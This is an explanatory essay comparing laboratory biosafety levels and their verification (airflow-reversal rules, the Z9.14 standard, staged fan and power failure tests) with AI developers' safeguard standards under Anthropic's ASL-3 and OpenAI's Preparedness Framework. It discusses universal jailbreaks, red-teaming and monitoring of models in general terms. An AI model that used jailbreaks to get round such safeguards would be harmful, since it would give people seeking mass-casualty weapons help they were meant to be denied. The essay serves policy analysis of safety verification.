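# Checking that laboratory containment and AI safeguards meet their declared level

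## The hazard, the required protection, and whether the protection works

Laboratories that work with dangerous microbes depend on containment, the combination of working habits, equipment and building design that keeps an organism away from staff and people outside. The field of biosafety sorts organisms into classes and protection into levels. Since 2023, some AI developers have used a similar scheme. They set out in advance how capable a model may become at a dangerous task, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before it needs stronger safeguards. They also declare which standard of safeguards each model runs under.

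A declared level is a claim about what the protection should do. A visitor who reads "BSL-3" (biosafety level 3) on a laboratory door learns what the designers and managers intend for the room. To find out whether the room does it, somebody has to test it. Three questions are in play, and they have different kinds of answer:

- How dangerous is the organism, or the model? The answer is a hazard classification, and experts can give it without looking at any particular building or safeguard.
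- What protection does it need? The answer is a tier, meaning a declared level of protection such as BSL-3.
- Does this installation, as it runs today, provide that protection? Answering this takes verification: checking, with documented evidence, that the protection in place meets its tier.

### Risk groups, biosafety levels and barriers

In the United States, the hazard classification comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Under its amended guidelines (NIH, 2024), anyone choosing containment for an experiment starts by assessing "the risk of the agent itself". NIH sorts agents into four risk groups according to their ability to cause disease in humans and the treatments available. Risk Group 1 agents do not make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, but prevention or treatment may exist. For Risk Group 4 agents, prevention or treatment is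 usually unavailable, according to the chart in UAB's *Risk Group Classification*. Because the classification considers treatments, a new drug or vaccine can lower an organism's risk group even if the organism itself has not changed.

The tiers are the four biosafety levels, which US laboratories take from a manual published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH. Each level combines practices, safety equipment and a type of facility, and protection increases from BSL-1 to BSL-4. According to the description that Augusta University reproduces, people at BSL-1 typically work on open benches in rooms that need not be separate from the building's general traffic. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 is for the most dangerous agents.

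People can mistake an agent's risk group for its required biosafety level because both scales run from 1 to 4. The University of Illinois warns that the groups "correlate with but do not equate to" the levels, and that a risk assessment has to establish how closely they match in a given case. Stony Brook University notes that staff may safely handle some Risk Group 3 agents at BSL-2 under certain conditions. The trade magazine Lab Manager calls the phrase "a Level 3 organism" a category error and says it usually means somebody skipped the risk assessment.

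The risk assessment bases the choice of level on the planned procedure as well as on the microbe. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the current version of the manual, names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle. In CIDRAP News' *Biosafety experts comment on reported CDC lab problems* (2012), biosafety consultant John Keene said that most organisms that require BSL-3, including the bacterium that causes anthrax, occur normally in nature. The extra risk, he said, comes from taking them out of that environment and growing them in high numbers.

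NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which accompanies a draft policy to replace the present guidelines, asks whether the risk groups remain useful as a baseline, particularly for genetically modified agents, or whether laboratories should use the biosafety levels instead. The comment period runs to 19 October 2026. The draft policy tells an institution's biosafety committee to assess which containment level a project needs and, as a separate task, to assess the facilities, procedures and people that will provide it.

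Containment also has primary and secondary barriers. UNC's *Biological Safety Manual* defines primary barriers as those "directly at the level of the hazard". The principal one is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure in which a researcher handles the organism. Secondary barriers are the room and its air system, which at BSL-3 should produce directional airflow, meaning air that moves from clean areas towards potentially contaminated ones. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to its *Biosafety FAQ’s* (2012), primary containment protects the workers and their immediate surroundings, and secondary containment protects the world outside the laboratory. A fault in the room's air system therefore releases nothing by itself, and the direction of the air matters to people in the corridor only if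 something has escaped from the cabinet or whatever else was holding it.

### Three cases

A BSL-3 laboratory can pass every test while holding only a mild organism that BSL-2 would contain. The test report is good evidence about the laboratory's walls and fans, but not about which organisms are stored there. Nothing is wrong with this arrangement, because the room is as tight as before and the organism is no more dangerous for being in it. NIH's guidelines, as reproduced by the University of South Carolina, address a similar case. They require researchers working with less demanding organisms to follow all BSL-3 practices when BSL-3 experiments are going on in the same room.

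The opposite case, a dangerous organism in a room that may not contain it, arose at the CDC's laboratories in Atlanta. On 16 February 2012, CDC safety inspector Eddie Jackson emailed a senior safety official about a tour of Building 18, which housed anthrax, SARS and monkeypox. He reported that as a door closed, "a very noticeable puff of air" came through a slit in the window into the clean corridor. He did not know whether this was a fluke or the norm, according to East Idaho News' *CDC Under Attack for ‘Serious’ Air Containment Problems*. UPI's *Problems reported in U.S. germ laboratory* (2012) reports that the visitors in the corridor were not wearing protective gear.

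The outward airflow was probably not very dangerous, according to the two specialists CIDRAP News consulted, although neither knew the building's layout or had airflow measurements. Joseph Kanabrocki, then in charge of biosafety at the University of Chicago, pointed out that staff at BSL-3 always handle pathogens inside primary containment, so the outward air would have been a hazard only if it had coincided with a major spill and a failure of the back-up systems. Keene similarly said that "containment does not mean contaminated". Kanabrocki was also not convinced that the rooms ran at positive pressure all the time.

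Both points are fair, but they concern the danger to the visitors. Neither they nor one puff of air at one door can establish whether the room was providing BSL-3 containment. Tests exist to resolve uncertainty like Jackson's. The Federal Select Agent Program's slides on what laboratories must check, *BSL-3/ABSL-3 and BSL-4/ABSL-4 Verification* (the "A" is for animal facilities), now count an observed reversal of airflow as a major problem, after which the laboratory must repeat the verification of its air system. Throughout the episode, the organisms remained equally dangerous and the room kept its designation, but there was less reason to believe that the designation was accurate.

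In the remaining case, the required protection changes but the building does not. In May 2020 the CDC issued interim guidelines that called for handling COVID-19 specimens at BSL-3, and NIH then treated the virus, SARS-CoV-2, as a Risk Group 3 agent. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) reports that NIH withdrew the interim classification on 20 December 2024 and moved the virus to Risk Group 2. The CDC had lowered its recommended minimum to BSL-2 after reviewing the pathogen's current characteristics and its impact on the population. A laboratory that had been working on the virus at BSL-3 still had the same fans, filters and doors, and its test results did not change, but it now had more protection than the new minimum.

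In its 2024 amendments, NIH placed West Nile virus and Saint Louis encephalitis virus in Risk Group 2. UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024) gives the reason as consistency with the containment guidance in the CDC manual. The hazard classification was changed to match the recommended protection, whereas in the textbook order the hazard is classified first and the protection follows from it. Committees judge both and revise them on their own timetables, but the condition of a particular room depends on its fans, its seals and the people who maintain them.

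### Commissioning, certification and verification

Commissioning is one of three terms for checking a laboratory that professionals confuse. It is the process, running from design to handover, of showing that a new or altered facility performs as specified. Keene described it to CIDRAP News as proof that the builders met the specifications. Commissioning therefore can't show whether the specifications themselves are adequate. If the drawings for a BSL-3 suite left out the anteroom, the buffer space between the laboratory and the public corridor, the finished building could match them exactly and still fall short of its level. *USA Today*, which broke the Atlanta story, reported that CDC records suggested cost and delays had led the agency not to build the anterooms there. Both experts were puzzled, since the rules require that separation.

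Certification is a formal statement, by a qualified person or body, that an item or facility passed defined tests. People use the word more or less broadly. The Federal Select Agent Program uses it for components, chiefly safety cabinets and air filters, and uses "verification" for the air system and the facility as a whole. Keene used "certification" for a much wider review, meant to demonstrate that the whole process keeps spills and other hazards contained. The review covers management plans and operating procedures, so that daily practice does not undermine the engineering. When a laboratory is described as "certified", it is therefore worth asking which parts passed, and which tests.

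Verification is the broadest of the three. It establishes whether the laboratory meets the requirements of its tier, using commissioning records, certificates for cabinets and filters, and direct checks of the room, including tests of how air moves when a fan or the power fails. It is repeated whenever something changes or breaks, even long after construction.

### Capability thresholds and the activation of ASL-3

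Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built the same separation into its safety policy. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 uses capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model would pose meaningfully more risk if its existing safeguards stayed as they were. Each threshold has required safeguards from a series of AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-2 was then the baseline for all the company's models.

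A model crosses the CBRN-3 threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. The policy then requires ASL-3 protection. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires safeguards that are robust to persistent attempts at misuse. The ASL-3 security standard requires strong protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without any safeguards. ASL-3 is thus the name of a tier of protection. The company sometimes applies the name to models instead, as when its report on the standard refers in passing to "ASL-3 models", which is the same mistake as writing "Level 3 organism".

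Under the policy, the company assesses the hazard and the protection separately. In the capability assessment, staff test versions of the model without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, because refusals may hide what the model can do. This is like judging how dangerous a pathogen is without considering the cabinet around it. In the safeguards assessment, the company then evaluates whether the protections meet the required standard and documents its case in a safeguards report.

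The capability assessment puts the burden of proof on Anthropic, which can keep a model at ASL-2 only by making a positive case that the model is far enough below the threshold. It must map the plausible threats, produce strong test evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, show that researchers with realistic resources cannot draw them out, and forecast how further training might change these results. If it cannot make that case, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates "a substantial period" in which it cannot rule out the risk to its satisfaction, even though models are not demonstrably close to a threshold.

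Claude Opus 4 fell in that gap. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below CBRN-3 for ASL-2, but it had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put the stronger protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted them ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to need practice. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model Anthropic assessed alongside it, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold.

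None of this established that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, and Anthropic did not claim that it had. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, wrote that it had "not determined" whether the model required the standard, and left open a return to ASL-2 if further evaluation showed that the older protections were sufficient. It did determine that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4.

The nearest biosafety parallel is SARS-CoV-2 in May 2020, when officials also chose a high tier based on the data they had and lowered it later. They assigned the virus an interim risk group, whereas Anthropic chose a tier of protection without classifying the hazard. This seems a sensible way to handle an unresolved hazard when the burden of caution is fairly small. By the company's account, the safeguards needed a moderate amount of extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests by mistake.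 But it means the "ASL-3" label on Claude Opus 4 is not a finding about how dangerous the model is.

Activating a standard does not show that the safeguards meet it. Anthropic argued that point separately, matching its measures to the seven criteria of the deployment standard. It said it believed the measures were robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's CBRN-related capabilities. At launch, the defence's central classifiers, which are models that screen conversations and block harmful content, covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also expected that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect", and it left the fuller case for the safeguards to a separate report.

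## Turning a containment level into a test that can be failed

An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed before a test, that separates a pass from a failure. "The room must be well sealed" is too vague to be one, because two careful inspectors could disagree about the same room. Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis, in *Standard ANSI Z9.14* (2012), describe a usable criterion from the US Department of Agriculture's manual for its research buildings. Testers lower the pressure in the closed room to 500 pascals below the pressure outside, a difference about equal to the pressure of five centimetres of water, and wait 20 minutes. The room passes only if at least 250 pascals of the difference remain in two consecutive tests.

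Many of the requirements that make up a biosafety level are aims, such as keeping air moving inwards. Somebody has to turn each aim into a criterion before a test can show whether a laboratory achieves it. AI developers have to do the same with their own standards.

### The rule against reversed airflow

In the fifth edition of the US biosafety manual, the BMBL, which was current in 2012, CDC and NIH called for BSL-3 laboratories designed so that "under failure conditions the airflow will not be reversed". A BSL-3 room stays at a lower pressure than the corridor because its exhaust fan removes more air than the supply fan brings in. The rule is meant to prevent what happens if the exhaust fan stops and the supply fan keeps running: the pressure in the room rises and air flows out around the door, along with anything suspended in it.

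The rule came without a test method. A tester has to decide whether to stage a failure of one fan, the mains power, the control system, or several together. The tester also has to choose which door to watch and what counts as a reversal, since air may move outwards for a second or two while the system adjusts. The puff of air that Eddie Jackson noticed at a closing door in Atlanta raises the same difficulty. Without a limit on how long or how far the air may move, two inspectors can both follow the manual and still disagree about whether the puff was a reversal or a passing disturbance.

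Designers face the problem before testers do. They usually protect against a broken fan with redundancy, meaning a spare that takes over. But according to Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis, no basic standard for BSL-3 defined how much redundancy a laboratory needed. Two architects could follow the same sentence in the manual and design buildings that survive different failures. The manual is advisory, yet several agencies and jurisdictions had adopted it as their governing document for designing, building and verifying these laboratories, so people were using a sentence written as guidance to decide whether a laboratory passed.

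### The gap analysis of 2012

Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis searched regulations, standards and guidance for a complete method of checking that a BSL-3 ventilation system works, and found none. Laboratories with similar functions and risks used different tests, and many could not meet the recommendation against reversed airflow. Users of older laboratories discovered this when they renovated or retested, and asked for help performing the tests. The federal select agent regulations covered who could possess, use and transfer the listed pathogens and toxins, but defined no method for verifying a laboratory's performance. NIH's design manual set fairly detailed minimum standards for NIH's own buildings, but it also had no general test method.

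The two authors found mostly checklists, from NIH, state health departments and universities. A checklist can remind an inspector to confirm that air flows inwards, but it does not explain how to provoke a failure or how long to watch afterwards. Canadian guidance went further and called for a check at every door with a smoke pencil, a small source of visible smoke, but the authors found no Canadian method for testing the performance of the whole ventilation system. In their account of the United Kingdom, they reported that clients had asked North American commissioning companies to write the test procedures as well as carry them out, an arrangement that lets a company choose the pass mark for its own test.

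According to the paper, the lack of clear language led owners to spend an "enormous" amount of time and money satisfying "subjective" demands during testing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already published a similar view from its expert panel, which wanted national standards that were "not subject to local interpretation" and that allowed for the failure of one or more backup systems. The office added that anyone relying on a set of failure scenarios must test them in practice.

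Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis were the chair and vice-chair of the committee then writing a new standard, so they were arguing for their own project. They say "many" laboratories could not meet the rule but not how many, and part of their evidence is engineers' frustration and conversations at national meetings. The claim is also a little odd, because no test for the rule existed. Some failures are clear without an agreed method. If stopping the only exhaust fan sends smoke into the corridor for a full minute, the laboratory has failed on any reading of the rule. In borderline cases, though, the result would have depended on who did the testing. The main finding, that no complete method existed, is easier to trust, because anybody could have refuted it by producing one.

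Exact criteria did exist for a different property, the tightness of the room. The Department of Agriculture's pressure test is one, and Australian guidelines for Physical Containment Level 3, which the two authors treat as equivalent to BSL-3, had another. At a pressure difference of 200 pascals, a new laboratory could leak no more than 120 litres of air a minute, and after commissioning the limit rose to 1,200. A laboratory that leaked 500 litres a minute would fail at handover and pass a year later. Because the limits are numbers, people can see that choice and dispute it. Neither test establishes the direction of airflow, because a tightly sealed room can still push air into the corridor if its exhaust fan fails and someone opens the door.

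### What Z9.14 added

The committee's work appeared as ANSI/ASSE's *Testing and Performance-Verification Methodologies for Ventilation Systems* (2014), usually called Z9.14. ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, and ASSE was the American Society of Safety Engineers, now the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP). A revised edition followed on 31 March 2020, according to NIH (2020).

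The revised edition, ASSP's *Testing and Performance-Verification Methodologies for Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3)* (2020), covers what the BMBL rule left open. It includes directional airflow, pressure reversal and failure testing, with fan failures, backup power, alarms and the order in which equipment shuts down and restarts. It also covers the supply and exhaust systems, filters, anterooms, doors and room sealing that the airflow depends on. Testers inspect documents as well as equipment, and the standard also addresses the testers' qualifications.

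ANSI describes the approach as based on risk assessment and performance. "Performance-based" means the standard addresses the result a system achieves, whereas a prescriptive rule would specify the hardware, such as two exhaust fans of a given size. The risk assessment helps the laboratory decide which tests it needs. In their preview of the standard, Memarzadeh and DiBerardinis described a graduated approach that matches the containment goals to the agent and the work. On that principle, a laboratory that sprays an airborne pathogen at animals has reason to stage more failures, and more severe ones, than one that opens a few patient samples a week.

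This flexibility means that two BSL-3 laboratories can both follow Z9.14 and still run different tests, which was the first complaint in the gap analysis. But they now have a shared set of methods to draw on and a risk assessment that should explain the difference, so an outsider can at least question the explanation.

Judgement is also involved after the tests. NIH reports that the 2020 edition left the basic guidance unchanged but added more detailed procedures and risk matrices, which are tables for ranking faults, typically by likelihood and severity. It also added steps for correcting faults repeatedly until they are resolved "to management's satisfaction", so the laboratory's managers have some say in what counts as good enough.

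Z9.14 is voluntary and binds a laboratory only when a regulator, a funder or the owner adopts it. Its committee leaders called its methods "optional" in 2012, and the catalogue description of the 2014 ANSI/ASSE edition refers to "recommendations". The standard covers only ventilation and the systems connected with it. It relies on existing standards for safety cabinets and fume hoods, and leaves the management of biological risk to a separate document, so a laboratory with badly trained staff could meet every part of it.

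The catalogue entry for the ASSP standard still lists the 2020 edition as active. A sixth edition of the BMBL has come out since the gap analysis, so the complaint about "no air reversal" concerns the wording of the fifth.

### "Persistent attempts to misuse"

Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard has an aim much like the BMBL's. It requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, but does not specify how persistent the attempts may be or how often one may succeed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the phrase has several reasonable interpretations and explains which one the company chose.

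The standard's seven criteria are more specific, but they rely on adverbs too. One requires red teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards to measure how well they hold, to show that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" obtain information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophic harm. Another requires the company to find and repair any breach "promptly enough". A third comes close to requiring an acceptance criterion, because Anthropic must specify in advance the evidence that would show the system running within the accepted range of risk. In response, Anthropic lists what it will monitor, including leaked credentials and the number of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses, but it gives no value at which any of these would count as a failure.

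Anthropic interpreted the overall aim as two tasks, identifying the "most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help people make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and placing "significant obstacles" on those paths. The path it considered most important was the use of jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, so a person who has one can keep getting advice over the weeks or months that a weapons project would take. When Anthropic made its commitment, such jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company understood the standard's purpose as ending that situation. It counted only the harm that a capable AI system adds to what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023.

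Anthropic named two stricter readings and rejected both. Under the first, the safeguards would have to cover every path to harm, including very unlikely ones. Under the second, they would have to be completely effective against the threats the company had identified. Anthropic argued that its policy provides for monitoring and rapid repair, which implies that defences will sometimes come under strain. It also argued that the policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" measures, and that the drawbacks of extreme restrictions would outweigh their benefits and could draw effort away from other ways of reducing risk.

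The textual argument works against a demand for perfect safeguards, but it doesn't fully support Anthropic's own reading, because a standard can be much stricter than "significant obstacles" without requiring perfection. For instance, a company could require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours, which would be compatible with everything in the policy about monitoring and repair.

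Anthropic also published its reading of the standard in the same report in which it concluded that it had met the standard. It may well have settled on the reading first, but outsiders cannot confirm this, and a criterion only protects against wishful thinking if it is set before the result is known. Outsiders also cannot check whether the chosen paths are the likeliest, because the details of the threat models are internal. To its credit, the company tells critics plainly where its protection is weaker: against attackers who need only a little guidance, and against approaches to these weapons other than the ones it focused on.

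This was the position in May 2025. Anthropic has since amended its policy, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes including a new version of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly requires a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm before the company releases it. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

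To choose safeguards under OpenAI's framework, staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in a particular deployment. They match each one with safeguards, and for each safeguard they choose a way to measure how well it works and an "efficacy threshold". The threshold can serve as an acceptance criterion, but OpenAI sets it for each deployment, so the framework does not commit the company to any particular value.

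OpenAI also gives no rule for combining the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reads the evidence and decides whether it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. If so, it recommends deployment, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself, so the pass mark can change with other companies' behaviour, which is unusual. OpenAI may make such a change only if it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, the company announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

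OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published with the framework, says the update brought "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, disputes that there is much of a requirement. The post approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", meaning how sure the company must be that they work. Its sharpest criticism is that sufficiently minimizing the risk is, more or less by definition, both necessary and enough at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't specify what the High level in particular requires. It finds the biology threshold similarly unclear, since it could refer to helping 0.01% of novices or all of them.

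The criticism seems right about the published wording. It would be less damaging if OpenAI published the efficacy thresholds it chose for each release, preferably before the tests. The post calls for something similar on security, in the form of statements that competent testers tried a named attack and failed. It also calls for companies to say which attackers they plan to withstand and which they do not, an idea it credits to Anthropic's policy.

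OpenAI's framework is still in use. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of the company's approach in May, when it published a companion document on legal requirements. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, partly because a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level and promised to halt further development until it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed the designation and set out required safeguards. The Critical level therefore had a capability threshold for more than a year before it had safeguards that anyone could test.

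### Setting a pass mark without measuring the risk

Anthropic responds to the demand for a number by arguing that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm are not feasible at present. It is uncertain whether AI will help someone build and use one of these weapons, nobody has yet established this empirically, and there are no solid real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk. This makes it difficult to set a precise target for how robust the safeguards should be.

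The part about harm is hard to dispute, but the part about targets doesn't follow from it, because an acceptance criterion need not mention harm. The Department of Agriculture's test uses pressure, measured in pascals, as a stand-in for danger, so a room can pass or fail without anyone estimating the probability that a worker or an animal falls ill. An AI developer could likewise set a limit on how quickly skilled people can break a safeguard, or on how long a known weakness goes unfixed. The dispute would then be about whether these measures track the danger, which is a harder question for AI than for a sealed room because attackers change their methods in response to the safeguards.

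Both companies have set targets of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI described a system that monitors its most capable models during training and testing, and wrote that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Someone could test these targets by staging an incident and timing the response.

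In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the red-teaming goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty combined. A report would assess whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties that had run from April to September. "More substantial" leaves room for argument, and Anthropic was judging its own work. The goal also concerns how good the company is at attacking its safeguards, so meeting it shows little about how well they resist attack. However, Anthropic did set the criterion before it had the results.

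### Two requirements rewritten

For the BMBL rule, a laboratory could adopt a criterion like this one:

*With the room in its normal working state and the doors closed, testers stop the running exhaust fan and, in a separate test, cut the mains power. From the moment of failure until the system is steady again, smoke held at the laboratory door must never move out of the laboratory. One outward movement in either test is a failure.*

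Each clause specifies something the original sentence left open. Some of the choices are debatable. A laboratory with a sealed anteroom might argue that a two-second airflow reversal into it is harmless. Its risk assessment might support a looser limit, but the laboratory would have to write that limit down before anyone stopped the fan.

The material for an AI criterion is already in Anthropic's safeguards report. The company expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It offered this as a forecast. If such jailbreaks turned out to be far more common, it would "consider costly remediations as needed", which is a promise to think about it. With the loosest figure in that range, a developer could turn the forecast into a pass mark:

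*In any 100 consecutive days after release, a highly effective universal jailbreak is publicly available on no more than 20 days, and on no more than 10 days in a row. A jailbreak counts if, on most of a list of questions fixed before release, it draws out at least half the detail that the unguarded model gives. Days on which the safeguards are switched off or broken count as well.*

The limit on consecutive days matters because of Anthropic's own account of the threat. Without it, the 20 days could all fall together, giving an attacker nearly three weeks of uninterrupted help. Ten days is the upper end of the time in which Anthropic says it can often make a rapid fix. The definition of "highly effective" matters just as much. Anthropic concedes that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak that weakens the model's answers still qualifies, so without a fixed rule the company could settle each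 doubtful case in its own favour. Anthropic already uses the half-detail mark in some of its automated tests.

Such a criterion would still cover only public jailbreaks. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a related measure in OpenAI's framework, the prevalence of jailbreaks in past deployments, is poor evidence that safeguards would stop a sophisticated team from repeatedly breaking a new model. A developer worried about that team would need a second criterion, such as requiring that skilled red-teamers fail to break the safeguards after a set number of hours.

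## How a BSL-3 laboratory is tested

Testing a BSL-3 laboratory starts on paper, well before the room is built. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Strategies in Commissioning for Bio-Safety* divides commissioning into five phases: planning, design, construction, acceptance and warranty. To illustrate them, suppose a university is building a small BSL-3 laboratory for work on an airborne bacterium. It will have one main room, an anteroom, an exhaust fan with a spare, and an emergency generator. The laboratory and all its measurements below are invented.

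### From the first requirements to handover

In the planning phase, the people who will use, run and maintain the laboratory write the owner's performance requirements, a document describing what the laboratory has to do. The requirements must reflect the organisms that staff will handle, so the university's version specifies inward airflow at all times and a room that staff can seal and fumigate. The university also appoints a commissioning authority, the person or firm that manages the process, and agrees on a plan for who will test what, and when.

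During design, the commissioning authority compares the drawings with the requirements. Consulting-Specifying Engineer warns that designers must show how to seal penetrations (points where pipes or cables pass through walls), not just call for all of them to be sealed. Designers also have to define the order in which equipment starts and stops, and specify sensors good enough for the job. Equipment that needs maintenance should not sit above the laboratory ceiling, since each access panel is a likely weak point in the boundary.

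Some design decisions exist only to make testing possible. The University of California's *Biosafety Level 3 (BSL-3) Laboratory Design Standards* (2020) require walls that can withstand the pressure surges caused by ventilation tests, and sealed penetrations that stay visible so inspectors can find them. The commissioning authority also drafts the test procedures during design, which makes it harder to fit the tests to the finished room.

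During construction, the commissioning authority reviews the manufacturers' data and the contractors' drawings, and finalises the test procedures. Contractors fill in checklists as they install each system. The authority verifies the checklists, which show when the equipment is ready for testing.

In the acceptance phase, the systems have to work together for the first time. Supply air, exhaust air, plumbing, fire alarms, emergency power and the safety cabinets all affect one another, and a fault in one can mean that the whole laboratory fails. A thorough commissioning authority therefore writes tests for "what if" situations as well as normal running. The warranty phase, which follows handover, includes interviews with the people who use and maintain the laboratory. It also includes tests in other seasons, because a ventilation system that passes in spring has not been tested in summer heat.

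### Three failures, staged on purpose

For laboratories that hold select agents, the most demanding part of acceptance is a set of staged failures. The regulation behind them, eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety* (August 2026 text), states briefly that containment must be "sufficient to contain" the organism. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) on BSL-3 verification is more detailed, and requires someone with expertise in the ventilation system to test it before the laboratory opens. The policy lists three failure conditions and what must happen in each, depending on whether the laboratory has backup equipment.

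| Condition | With backup equipment | Without backup equipment |
|---|---|---|
| An exhaust fan, or part of one, breaks | The spare fan takes over, with no reversal of air from the laboratory into clean areas | Inward airflow falls to a "static" condition, with no air flowing out |
| The supply and exhaust fans lose power together | The system moves to emergency power with no reversal | The system becomes static, with no air flowing out |
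| Normal power returns | The system moves from emergency to normal power with no reversal | The system restarts and returns to normal running with no reversal |

When an exhaust fan breaks, the supply fan takes a few seconds to respond, and in that time the pressure in the room briefly rises above the pressure outside, as Tiffini Lovelace, an architect at the commissioning firm WorkingBuildings, explains in Tradeline's *Getting BSL-3 Labs to Pass Failure Scenario Requirements* (2014). If the laboratory has a spare exhaust fan, the spare has to reach a useful speed before this happens, or the supply fan has to slow down enough to give it time. A laboratory with no spare has to stop the supply fan quickly enough that the pressure in the room rises no higher than the pressure outside.

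When the power fails, the supply and exhaust fans may stop turning at different times. If the supply fan coasts for longer, it can push air out of the room even though no equipment has power. A generator adds a second transition a little later, when the fans restart.

When normal power returns, the fans again have to change speed in the right order. This step is easy to neglect because the problem seems to be over. If supply airflow exceeds exhaust, air flows out of the room. No air escapes when the supply lags too far behind, but the negative pressure strains the ceiling and walls. According to Tradeline, this can last 30 to 90 seconds if the exhaust fans are much smaller than the supply fans and the system is badly installed or programmed.

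That load brought down the suspended ceiling in one isolation laboratory of the University of South Alabama's new BSL-3 building and badly damaged ceilings in others. It happened in August 2013, a month before the university planned to move in, after the controls contractor repeatedly shut down the ventilation while programming it. David Wood, who chaired the department, put the direct cost at almost $1 million. The university had hired WorkingBuildings to verify the building when construction was 95 per cent complete. Wood said that with hindsight he would have hired an independent commissioning team at the start of the design.

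A room that goes static passes the test, but it contains air less securely than a room with inward airflow. With no airflow in either direction, a person walking through the door can carry air out. The policy allows this for laboratories with no backup, which seems reasonable for the few minutes staff need to stop work and leave, provided they know to do so.

The three conditions are also a minimum. They don't cover the loss of the supply fan alone or a fault in the controls, and control faults can be the worst of all. Lovelace described a laboratory where a pressure sensor in the ventilation system went wrong. The exhaust fans slowed as intended, but the supply fans kept blowing, lifted the suspended ceiling by two and a half inches and damaged the gas pipes that ran through it. The building automation system, the computer that controls and records the ventilation, logged an exhaust fan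 alarm but showed everything else as normal because it was not reading pressure in the right places. A commissioning team that relied on the computer's record would have missed the fault.

Some institutions therefore test for more kinds of failure. The University of California's *High-Containment Facility Operations, Maintenance, & Validation Standard* (2025) lists supply fan failure alongside exhaust fan failure and power loss, and the university repeats these tests every year.

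### What counts as a pass

The Federal Select Agent Program has one pass rule for all three conditions. The laboratory must document that no air originating in the laboratory room "travels all of the way outside the containment boundary". The anteroom counts as inside the boundary. The program also notes that a reading of positive pressure "is not necessarily an airflow reversal". If the reading was brief and weak, testers may repeat the test and release smoke or dry-ice vapour at the foot of the closed door to watch the air.

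This is more lenient than the criterion described earlier for the BMBL rule, under which a single outward movement of smoke at the laboratory door meant failure. The policy accepts the argument that a short reversal into a closed anteroom does no harm, which makes the anteroom much more important. In a building without anterooms, as was reportedly the case in Atlanta, the laboratory door is the boundary, and any air that flows out through it has left containment.

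The smoke test is useful because a pressure gauge may not reflect how air is moving at the door. A gauge compares the pressure at two fixed points, and it may drift, respond slowly, or have an error larger than the difference it is measuring. Smoke shows which way the air is moving at the door, where it would escape.

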